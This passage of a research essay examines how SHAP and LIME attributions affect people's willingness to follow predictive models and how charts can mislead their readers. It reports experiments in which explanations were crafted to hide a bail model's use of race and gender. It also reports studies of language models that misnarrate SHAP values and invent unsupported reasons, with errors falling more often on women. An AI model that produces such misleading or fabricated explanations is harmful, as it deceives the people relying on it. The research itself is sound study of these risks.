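| Coefficients of a lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |

The placebo group saw random bars, which contain no information, but were still right 60.2% of the time on the larger set. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants looked at the errors displayed on the screen and chose the model with the smaller error on the current listing. This rule gives the right answer in five of the ten rounds on the smaller set and six of ten on the larger one, close to what people achieved. Participants who saw SHAP explanations were right 69.5% of the time, about nine points more than the placebo group. Without that group, SHAP would have appeared to add almost 20 points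 over guessing.

The experiment shows that real attributions can contain useful information that random ones lack. It can't show whether the bars themselves are persuasive, because every group saw bars and nobody had to rely on a prediction.

If people were persuaded just by seeing an attribution, they should follow wrong advice more often when they see one. In the pilot for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), lay people judging loan applications followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation and 62.5% of the time with a feature-based one. The rate was 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome, so some kinds of explanation may be more persuasive than others.

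An attribution can also make a model look incompetent. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, gave people an image classifier with local explanations. Participants underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A chart probably makes a model seem competent only if the chart looks reasonable. This is a problem for vendors whose accurate models rely on patterns no recruiter would think of.

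### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand things better than they do. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. After trying to write out how the devices worked, people gave themselves lower ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

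In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion with explanations based on SHAP. They ran a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, none of whom had a technical background. Participants used explanations of single predictions to form an idea of how the whole model worked. They became less confident in this idea after the researchers tested it.

The diet app may have produced a similar illusion, since eight of the ten people who read placebos thought they had understood how it worked. Data scientists can have this illusion too. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of their participants which of two homes in an earlier task had been harder to answer questions about. Fifteen said the first, and some felt they had learned to read the charts by the second. None of the fifteen had answered the questions about the second home correctly. Confidence was unrelated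 to scores among LIME users, although confident SHAP users tended to score well.

An illusion of understanding could make a manager more willing to adopt a model, because the model no longer seems opaque. That willingness would probably fade if someone asked the manager to explain how the model works. The illusion could also make the manager overrule the model more often, as in the overconfident troubleshooting at Tapestry. None of these studies measured both the illusion and people's use of a model, so the illusion's net effect on use is unknown.

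### Changing what people believe

A feature attribution can help people understand a model, or only make them feel that they do. It can also change what they believe about borrowers, apartments or job candidates. Bauer and colleagues tested this in an online investment game with 607 people.

In each round, a player has 10 units of money and reads ten characteristics of a borrower, such as how patient, competitive and agreeable the borrower is. The player can keep the money or lend it. A player who lends ends up with 20 units if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise. If the probability of repayment is $p$, lending yields $20p$ units on average, so lending is worthwhile when $p$ is above one half. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether they would repay.

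The game had three stages:

1. Players made ten decisions without help.
2. They made twenty decisions about new borrowers with a model's prediction of whether each would repay. Half of the players also saw LIME bars, green for evidence of repayment and red for evidence against it.
3. They decided about the ten borrowers from the first stage again, without help.

Players did not learn between rounds how their loans had turned out. The table gives the share of decisions that earned them the most money.

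| | Before | With the model | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction with LIME bars | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The LIME bars reduced the weight that players gave to the model's prediction by 26.8%, but hardly changed how accurate they thought the model was. Players with bars estimated its accuracy at 71.8%, and those without at 70.6%. Both estimates were close to the model's actual accuracy on these borrowers, which the supplement, *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, gives as 69.8%. The model was more accurate than either group's own predictions.

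Most of the damage came from one trait, competitiveness. Players already suspected that very competitive borrowers were less likely to repay. LIME's bars showed strong competitiveness as evidence against repayment, and seeing them more than tripled the weight players gave the trait. When the model predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, players with bars refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players without them. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so players with bars were in effect counting it twice.

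Players still gave extra weight to competitiveness and patience in the third stage, when they no longer had the model or the bars. They had considered agreeableness the most important trait, but LIME showed that it hardly affected the model's predictions. They relied on it less while the bars were visible, then went back to relying on it as before. So the bars reinforced existing beliefs more easily than they corrected them, which fits the confirmation bias that Wan and colleagues suspected among job counsellors.

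#### Estate agents and a different city

The game used unfamiliar traits so that players would have no strong opinions about them, which probably made their beliefs easier to change. In a second study, Bauer and colleagues therefore recruited 153 experts through a German real estate association and had them estimate prices per square metre for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in city, presence of a balcony, and the district's share of Green Party voters.

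The experts first used sliders to state how much each feature added to or took off the price. They then estimated eight prices with no help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros. Afterwards they set the sliders again. The experts learned nothing measurable about the market from predictions alone, as their beliefs moved by an average of €165, compared with €166 without help. With SHAP values, the average was €299.

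The researchers describe an expert's new belief as a mixture of the old one and the explanation:

$$\text{new belief}=a\times\text{old belief}+(1-a)\times\text{SHAP value}$$

By one estimate, explanations shifted about a quarter of the weight from an expert's old belief to the SHAP value. Suppose an expert thinks that a high share of Green voters adds €200 per square metre to the price, and the SHAP value is about €650. With a weight of $a=0.75$ on the old belief, the new belief is $0.75\times200+0.25\times650=312.5$, or about €310. Experts gave the SHAP value more weight when it agreed with them about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, especially if they had been confident.

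Finally, each expert priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, without any help.

| Average estimate for Chemnitz, per square metre | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who had seen no predictions | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Experts who had seen predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Experts who had seen SHAP values | €3,140 | €6,092 |

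Experts who had seen SHAP values seem to have applied what they had learned about Frankfurt and Cologne to a city that wasn't in the model's data. Their estimates were not significantly more or less accurate. The euro amounts are very uncertain, because each average in the bottom row comes from about 30 experts at most and the differences for districts with many Green voters are only marginally significant.

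Bauer and colleagues argue that following a prediction is unpleasant when its explanation contradicts your beliefs, because you have to admit to yourself that you were wrong, and flattering when the explanation fits them. Belief change therefore doesn't predict a general rise or fall in willingness to follow a model. Recruiters with different views of what makes a good employee might come to differ more in their decisions, because each would follow the same model on different candidates.

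### Choosing not to look

All these mechanisms require people to look at the explanation. Chan tested whether people want to in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and their choices could determine who received real loans of $10,000. An AI had classified one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. Most participants could choose whether to see an explanation, and some could also choose whether to see the prediction.

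According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, roughly 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. In the study's preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) planned for 2,500 participants and SHAP-based explanations. Some versions of the explanations covered only financial factors, and others included the borrowers' race and gender.

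Chan varied participants' pay to test whether they had a motive for avoiding explanations. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap almost disappeared when the borrowers' race and gender were replaced with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The participants with a stake in repayment apparently wanted to use the AI's advice without learning that it might discriminate.

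Participants had reason to expect the knowledge to be inconvenient. When an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, they were 7.4 points more likely to treat both borrowers equally instead of following the AI. In another part of the experiment, people could pay to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation. They imposed penalties about 50% larger on those who had chosen not to know.

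Motivated avoidance explains only part of the low demand. Many people with a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, though they had no money at stake. They may not have thought it worth reading, like the participants in the signature experiment who barely used the slider for the SHAP colours.

A second experiment suggests that people also misjudge when an explanation would be useful. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether an AI had rated a loan as high risk because of the borrower's two-year gap in employment. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they could now discount the AI's warning if it was based on the gap. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers explained this reasoning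 to them.

If staff avoid explanations, a firm could offer them, see staff adopt the model, and credit the explanations even though most staff never opened them. If the firm then made the explanations compulsory, staff might follow the model less, at least where the charts showed something they found unfair.

### How one experiment could separate the mechanisms

The mechanisms make different predictions about real and placebo attributions. The table compares each with showing the same prediction alone, for a sound model.

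| Mechanism | Real attribution | Placebo attribution | Further sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | More adoption if people approve of the model's reasoning | No increase | The increase is largest among people who can predict the model's output |
| Competence cue | More adoption | A similar increase | Even people who barely read the chart adopt the model more |
| Illusion of understanding | Probably more adoption | Probably more adoption | The increase shrinks after people try to explain the model |
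| Belief change | More reliance where the chart fits a person's beliefs, less where it conflicts | The same, but in response to false information | People judge cases differently even after the chart is gone |
| Motivated avoidance | Less reliance if the chart reveals something uncomfortable | Less reliance if the chart appears to reveal it | People with more at stake open the chart less often |

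An experiment could start by asking sales managers how much they think each feature matters. Each group would then see a real model's forecasts with no chart, with the correct SHAP chart, or with a chart from another case. That other case should have a similar forecast, since managers might otherwise notice that the bars don't add up to the forecast shown. In each group with charts, half the managers would have to look at them and half could choose whether to. Some managers would also predict the model's output for a new case and explain their answer. At the end, all the managers would decide whether to let the model make the next month's forecasts, with a bonus for accuracy, and would make a few forecasts without it.

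Each manager should see only one kind of chart, because the investment game suggests that an attribution can still have effects after it is removed. If 34% of managers delegate without a chart, as in the hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, the experiment would need about 1,000 managers in each group to reliably detect a rise to 40%. Few companies have that many, so the first version would probably have to use paid volunteers, with a smaller trial among real managers to check whether they respond the same way.

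## Can an attribution mislead the person who reads it?

A correct SHAP chart can mislead a manager because its bars are easy to misread. A bar chart copied from another case would also mislead them, and a chart can be faulty without anyone noticing. A vendor or employer who wants people to accept a model can choose an explanation that makes the model look better than it is.

### Features that share the credit

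Suppose a model scores candidates only on experience, giving 60 points to those who have it and 20 to those who don't. Half of all candidates are experienced, so the average score is 40. Half of all candidates are over 35, and 80% of the over-35s are experienced, compared with 20% of the younger candidates.

One experienced candidate is over 35. Someone who knew only this candidate's age would expect a score of $0.8\times60+0.2\times20=52$. SHAP averages over the two orders in which someone could learn the candidate's age and experience.

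| Order | Experience adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first, then age | 20 | 0 |
| Age first, then experience | 8 | 12 |
| Mean | 14 | 6 |

Age gets 6 points although the model ignores it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers showing that this version of SHAP can give a large attribution to a completely irrelevant feature. The bar for age is calculated correctly, since older candidates do score higher on average. But a recruiter could easily conclude that the model rewards age, when changing the age in the file would not change the score.

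Most practical versions of SHAP treat the features as independent, which would give experience all 20 points and age none. This better reflects what the model uses, but it requires scoring made-up candidates, some of them nearly impossible, such as a 22-year-old with twenty years' experience.

Correlated features cause another problem when a developer retrains the model. Suppose the old version attributed 20 points of a candidate's score to experience, and the new version attributes 10 to experience and 10 to age. If the two features nearly always go together, most candidates' scores will barely change. But a test result worth 15 points, which used to rank second to experience, now ranks first. A recruiter might think the employer has changed its hiring policy.

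*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features so strongly correlated that equally good models can rank them in different orders. It proves that any method that ranks such features must either change the ranking when the model changes or be wrong about some of the models. Leaving the features unranked avoids this problem, but a bar chart sorted by size ranks them.

The problem also arises with real data. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP charts could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both.

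### Compared with whom?

SHAP bars also depend on the comparison group, which someone has to choose. For example, a simple formula might give candidates two points for each year of experience plus half their test mark. A candidate with five years' experience and a mark of 70 would score 45. The table shows this candidate's bars for three possible comparison groups.

| Comparison group | Its average experience | Its average mark | Its average score | Bar for experience | Bar for test |
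|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 7 years | 50 | 39 | −4 | +10 |
| Applicants for graduate jobs | 1 year | 70 | 37 | +8 | 0 |
| Current employees | 10 years | 60 | 50 | −10 | +5 |

In each row, the two bars and the group's average score add up to 45, so all three charts are correct. But a recruiter who saw only the first chart would attribute the candidate's score to the test, and one who saw only the second would attribute it to experience.

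Bordt and colleagues constructed a similar example with two population groups. Comparing a person with their own group rather than with everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. They point out that areas such as lending have no clear criteria for choosing the right group. With a label such as "compared with all applicants", the recruiter would at least know which comparison the developer had chosen.

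### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods can produce different charts for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method to understand a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

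Nearly all of them thought the sizes of bars from different methods could not be compared. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and a second in which it counted against the refusal.

Krishna and colleagues then measured how often six attribution methods disagreed. Their simplest measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

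$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{\text{number of features in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

If LIME and SHAP each list five features for a loan applicant and three appear on both lists, the agreement is $3/5$, or 60%. A stricter measure counts a feature only if it has the same position on both lists.

They first tested a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants that had only seven features. For some defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger for credit data with twenty features. It was severe for news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about images when the features were large patches rather than single pixels.

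In a separate study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners compared pairs of explanations and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. In about a third of cases, they chose a method because they thought it was inherently better, for example because its theory was sounder or its paper more recent. In another third, they chose the explanation that fitted their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Half of those 14 people used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, and just over a third had no way to resolve them.

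A recruiter has even less information, because hiring software usually displays one chart. If a data scientist picked the attribution method whose charts looked most sensible, that chart may reflect the data scientist's intuition as well as the model's behaviour.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being faulty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods are meant to measure the same thing. One method might measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, while SHAP compares the case with a whole group. Their results can differ just as a car's current speed can differ from its average speed. The paper proposes checking that both methods explain the same output, with the same features and baseline, before judging either one faulty.

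This is a good answer for a developer but a weaker one for a manager, who rarely knows which question the chart answers. Bordt and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that the differences between methods were their point. Each method highlights a different property of the model, and nothing in the model determines which property a reader should see.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement or make it visible. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, to a degree the developer can set. *XALIGN* (2026) shows users where methods agree and disagree, so that they can be more careful when the explanations conflict. It also warns that agreement doesn't show that the model is correct or fair.

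### What the impossibility results prove

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that when SHAP or Integrated Gradients gives a feature a positive attribution, increasing that feature won't necessarily raise the model's score. People often assume it will. If a chart shows that experience added 10 points to a candidate's score, for example, they may conclude that more experience would add more.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose two models use only years of experience, and both give a candidate with five years a score of 60 and the average candidate a score of 50. The bars have to add up to the difference, so the bar for experience is +10 for both models.

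| | Score with 4 years | Score with 5 years | Score with 6 years | Bar for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | 60 | 62 | +10 |
| Model B | 62 | 60 | 58 | +10 |

Another year would help the candidate under model A and hurt them under model B. A recruiter who sees only the bar can't tell which model the employer uses. A bar of zero can be just as misleading, because it shows only that the candidate's score equals the average. One more year might still change the score a lot.

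The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the method's attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way near a case, such as giving higher scores for more experience. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

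$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out in a model that has the contrasting behaviour. Each is the figure for the model on which the person does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1, so the attribution does not guarantee better results than a coin toss.

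The proof makes two main assumptions. The first, which is nearly always true, is that the comparison group includes at least one case outside the range of values the person is asking about. The second is that the model comes from a family flexible enough to fit many differently shaped relationships, as neural networks can. The result doesn't apply to a linear formula, whose behaviour these attributions describe correctly.

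Because the theorem is about worst cases, SHAP might still work well for the models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on eight standard data sets, including one on credit approval. They checked whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME, which lacks the two properties, and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. On images, no method did noticeably better than chance.

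These results show that attributions are a poor basis for telling a rejected applicant what to change. They do not show that SHAP incorrectly measures how a prediction differs from an average. They also do not directly show whether managers who see SHAP values will follow the model when they should.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest a remedy, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Software could show the recruiter the score for the same file with four or six years of experience instead of five. To find out whether a feature matters anywhere within a range, the software would have to try many values. If a randomly chosen value has at least a probability $q$ of revealing the effect, the chance of detecting it with $n$ attempts is at least

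$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=0.1$, twenty attempts detect the effect 88% of the time. Checking many features in combination takes far more runs, which the researchers estimate at roughly 20,000 for one example with ten features.

### Faulty explanations that go unnoticed

A SHAP chart can look reasonable even when the model has learned nothing. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to detect breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on data with randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP charts for the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

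In Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, even obviously faulty explanations had little effect. The 1,058 participants, recruited online, guessed people's ages from photographs. Most saw a neural network's guess, and some also saw a heatmap that supposedly explained it. The heatmaps were of three kinds:

- correct ones from the network itself, which focused on the eyes, mouth and lines of the face;
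- ones from a different network, trained on pictures whose backgrounds gave away the age, which often highlighted the background;
- random ones, which highlighted areas around the edge of the picture.

All three kinds came with predictions from the same good network.

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and correct heatmap | 8.0 |
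| Prediction and heatmap from the other network | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat", a robot with a name and a picture | 8.0 |

The predictions improved people's guesses, but none of the heatmaps made a significant further difference. Pat's name and picture, which contained no information about the network, did as well as the correct heatmaps.

Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's, which is a measure of reliance rather than trust. Faulty heatmaps did not significantly reduce reliance, even when the prediction was inaccurate. But the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, since the random heatmaps could have moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the network's.

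Participants also rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, giving the correct heatmaps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. That gap is surprisingly small, given that the random heatmaps were unrelated to the face. Some people noticed the problem but followed the prediction anyway. One wrote that the network had done a poor job of recognising the face, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

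That decision was reasonable, because the predictions were equally good with every kind of heatmap. But users who disregard a bad explanation when the model is sound might also do so when the model is bad. The results differ from those of Ribeiro and colleagues, whose students lost trust in the husky classifier when they saw that it relied on snow. Those students had studied machine learning, and the snow suggested a specific way the classifier would fail. A red patch on a wall behind someone's head may not suggest such a specific failure.

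#### Right advice with a wrong explanation

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the model is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people with varying knowledge of birds to identify species from photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice with an explanation and could change their answer. The explanations were written descriptions or example pictures, not attributions, and some were deliberately wrong.

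*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that wrong explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) appear to have analysed the same participants, and they found that the effect of written and visual explanations also depended on how people prefer to process information.

*Don't Be Fooled* reports a related experiment with 160 participants. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes the task as recognising architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Wrong explanations made people worse at the task, both while they had the AI and when they worked alone afterwards, which *Don't Be Fooled* calls a misinformation effect.

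People may not doubt an explanation when the advice that comes with it seems right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which most participants who saw correct advice with a flawed explanation tried to make sense of the explanation rather than doubt the advice. They were more likely to question the AI when a visual and a written explanation contradicted each other.

The explanations did harm in the bird experiment but had little effect in the age experiment, perhaps because their content differed. A beginner who reads that a species has a red crest learns a supposed fact about birds and may apply it to the next picture. People learn much less from a coloured patch on a photograph. SHAP values in euros are more like the description of the crest, since the estate agents in Bauer and colleagues' study applied what they had learned from these values to another city. A faulty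 price attribution could therefore do lasting damage, although neither experiment tested this.

Both experiments also used explanations that were plainly right or wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that such studies don't show how people respond to different degrees of correctness. A real LIME chart is more likely to be slightly inaccurate than completely wrong, and slight errors are presumably less harmful and harder to notice.

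Technical training does not solve the problem. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found in *Interpreting Interpretability* that even data scientists trusted explanation tools too much. Krishna and colleagues summarise the study as showing that data scientists did not understand the methods well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. A recruiter therefore may not be able to rely on the company's data scientists to catch a misleading chart.

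### Explanations designed to win acceptance

People can manipulate feature attributions to hide a model's reliance on a protected trait such as race. A company may want its staff or a regulator to accept a model that they would reject if they understood it. So far, nobody has tried to deceive the reader of an attribution outside an experiment.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how much a misleading explanation could change people's minds. They recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. The students chose which of 37 pieces of information about defendants a model should and should not use. They most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

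The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that students most wanted it to use. It was a short list of if-then rules, so the researchers could show some students exactly how it worked. Other students saw one of three explanations, each a similar list of rules that closely matched the classifier's predictions. The main test included 41 of the students, and each saw only one list.

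| What students saw | Included race and gender? | Included jail and court record? | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 88% |

Fewer than one in ten students trusted the classifier after seeing its real rules, but almost nine in ten did after reading an explanation that left out race and gender and included the facts they wanted. Their comments confirmed that they were looking mainly for race and gender.

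All three explanations matched the classifier's prediction for at least 97% of defendants, so a company could truthfully advertise the misleading ones as highly accurate imitations of the model. The students had even read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are very uncertain, but a gap as large as 9.1% to 88% is unlikely to be chance. The explanations described the whole model and were not attributions. The students also only said whether they would deploy the model, and had no stake in the answer. Still, hiding what the model did produced one of the largest effects of an explanation on willingness to adopt a model.

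Letting people question the model may offer some protection. The six remaining students could explore it interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to show that this works reliably. Any protection also depends on people thinking of the right question and the software answering it accurately.

### When the explainer and the reader want different things

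Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately designed explanations to mislead people. Bordt and colleagues argue that an explainer can also mislead people just by choosing among legitimate explanations.

They distinguish between cooperative and adversarial situations. A developer looking for errors in a model wants the most informative explanation available, and so does a company building a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. But a bank that has refused a loan does not want to give the applicant grounds for a complaint. If the law requires an explanation, the bank can choose the method, its settings, the comparison group and even the model. Many of these choices are defensible, so an outsider can hardly prove bad faith.

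Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model's decision generally has no single true reason with which an examiner could compare the bank's explanation. The examiner can check that the explanation is consistent with the model, but not that it is the correct one among several consistent explanations.

Even this check requires the examiner to be able to run the model on cases they choose. An examiner who can do that could test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women with similar finances, and would not need the bank's explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that attributions are useful for finding errors and for research, but of little value, or even harmful, when the parties' interests conflict.

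The argument is convincing for rejected applicants, but less so for managers and recruiters. Bordt and colleagues treat the developer and the organisation that uses the model as on the same side, because their interests typically align. A recruiter and a software vendor both benefit from good hires, but the vendor also benefits when recruiters accept a mediocre score, at least until somebody notices. Bordt and colleagues note that people have a reason to explain honestly when they expect a long relationship in which others can test what they say. Recruiters seldom learn how rejected candidates would have performed, which weakens the vendor's incentive to explain honestly.

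A regulator or a large customer could restrict the explainer's choices by fixing the method and comparison group in advance. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and the template for disclosing unstable rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility* would at least make some of the choices visible. These measures would make it harder to pick a flattering chart for each case. They would not settle which comparison group was right, and the company could still choose among equally accurate models with different attributions.

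### Should companies use a simpler model instead?

Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding the need for post-hoc explanations by using interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in places, because one that matched the opaque model everywhere could replace it. Rudin also disputes that companies have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model, at least for data with a moderate number of meaningful features, such as credit records.

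For data in tables, the accuracy figures that Krishna and colleagues report for their own models give little support to the usual objection that complex models predict better. Krishna and colleagues and Lakkaraju and Bastani both give this objection as a reason for explaining opaque models rather than replacing them.

| Model | Accuracy on data about defendants | Accuracy on credit data |
|---|---|---|
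| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much like a points formula, did about as well as the best complex model on both data sets. The credit test covered only 200 people, so its small differences mean little. Krishna and colleagues were also studying explanations, not trying to build the best possible model. The comparison doesn't show how well simple models would handle images or long texts, for which interpretable models are much harder to build. Still, a company that scores applicants on a few dozen facts can test a simple model before assuming that it needs an opaque one.

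Bordt and colleagues think that most of their criticism would not apply to interpretable models, but they knew of no research on how such models fare when the explainer and the reader have opposing interests. They also warn that requiring simple models might hold back innovation. Rudin's proposal would remove the risk that a separate explanation misrepresents the model, but a company could still choose a simple model that suits its own interests.

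The experiments with apartment prices, Tapestry's allocators and the stock-keeping task suggest that people wouldn't necessarily use an interpretable model well either. A company might have good reasons to choose one, such as easier auditing, but it can't assume that its managers will be more willing to follow it.

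## Does turning an attribution into written prose change its effect?

A vendor who wants recruiters to accept an opaque model can replace the bar chart with a paragraph without changing the model. For the candidate with a score of 80, the chart attributes 22.5 points to the test result and 17.5 to experience. A language model might write that the candidate "stands out for an excellent test result" and that their experience also helped, "because it suggests someone who will settle in quickly".

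That last reason is not in the chart, so the language model made it up. Justifications of this kind changed attitudes most in Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors. Prose may therefore persuade people partly by adding justifications that have no basis in the calculation.

### How a language model narrates SHAP values

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual process.

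1. The predictive model scores a case, and SHAP computes each feature's contribution.
2. Software ranks the features by the size of their contributions and keeps the top few (three in this study).
3. It puts them into a prompt, along with a description of the data, a note on what SHAP values mean, the person's details and typical figures for accepted applicants.
4. The language model writes a short text, following instructions on content and style.

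A written explanation can be wrong because the text misdescribes the attribution or because the attribution misdescribes the model. For example, SHAP may give age 6 points in a predictive model that ignores age. If the language model then writes "your age helped your application", it reports the chart correctly but misleads the applicant.

Van den Bulck and her co-authors measured the second kind of error by having five language models write explanations of 100 unfavourable predictions from each of four data sets. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation for comparison with the SHAP values. One data set described employees of Saudi companies, and the researchers imagined an employer who denies promotion to anyone predicted to leave.

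| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| Mistral Large | 98.0% | 92.3% | 85.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 93.0% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.6% | 64.0% | 87.3% |

The two small models did badly, given that guessing at random would get the direction right half the time. Across all the data sets, 86% of the errors in direction presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better. More women than men had this level of experience, so GPT-4o-mini gave the right direction for the most important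 feature to 70% of the men but only 37% of the women.

Some models generated made-up reasons when none of the top three features supported the decision. Their explanations to students who had never failed a class included the claim that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

*How good is my story* (2024) found a similar pattern after its researchers deliberately altered the SHAP values. The language models made the most mistakes about the number of classes a student had failed, which fits the idea that they "correct" values that seem unreasonable. This could make a faulty model harder to catch. If a model has learned to reward failed classes, the chart would show it, but the narrative might hide it.

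Software can catch many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one component extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP table. Another then explains what needs correcting. The comparison doesn't test the reasons the text gives for a feature's effect, because the table contains no reasons.

Using a better language model also makes the texts more accurate, and Van den Bulck and colleagues expect accuracy to keep improving. But sending applicants' details to an outside provider raises privacy concerns, and the small models that a company could run itself produced less accurate texts.

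### When the AI explains its own advice

A narrated attribution differs from the reasons a language model gives for its own recommendation. If a language model reads a CV, recommends rejecting the candidate and explains why, nobody has computed an attribution. Readers therefore have no table of attributions to check the explanation against, and the explanation may not reflect what produced the recommendation.

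Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and useful if it helps the reader achieve something, such as making a more accurate decision. A fluent paragraph is nearly always plausible, whether or not it is faithful.

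### What readers prefer

Recruiters in a small design study liked written explanations, partly because they could use the text to persuade other people. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, interviewed two recruiters, two job candidates and two company representatives about software that matches people with vacancies. Each participant saw a text written by ChatGPT, a bar chart, and a diagram of the links between candidates, vacancies and types of job.

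The recruiters said the text gave them talking points for convincing a candidate and a company to agree to a match. They would look first at matches with a sensible explanation, although they still wanted to check the CV themselves. They found the chart largely irrelevant.

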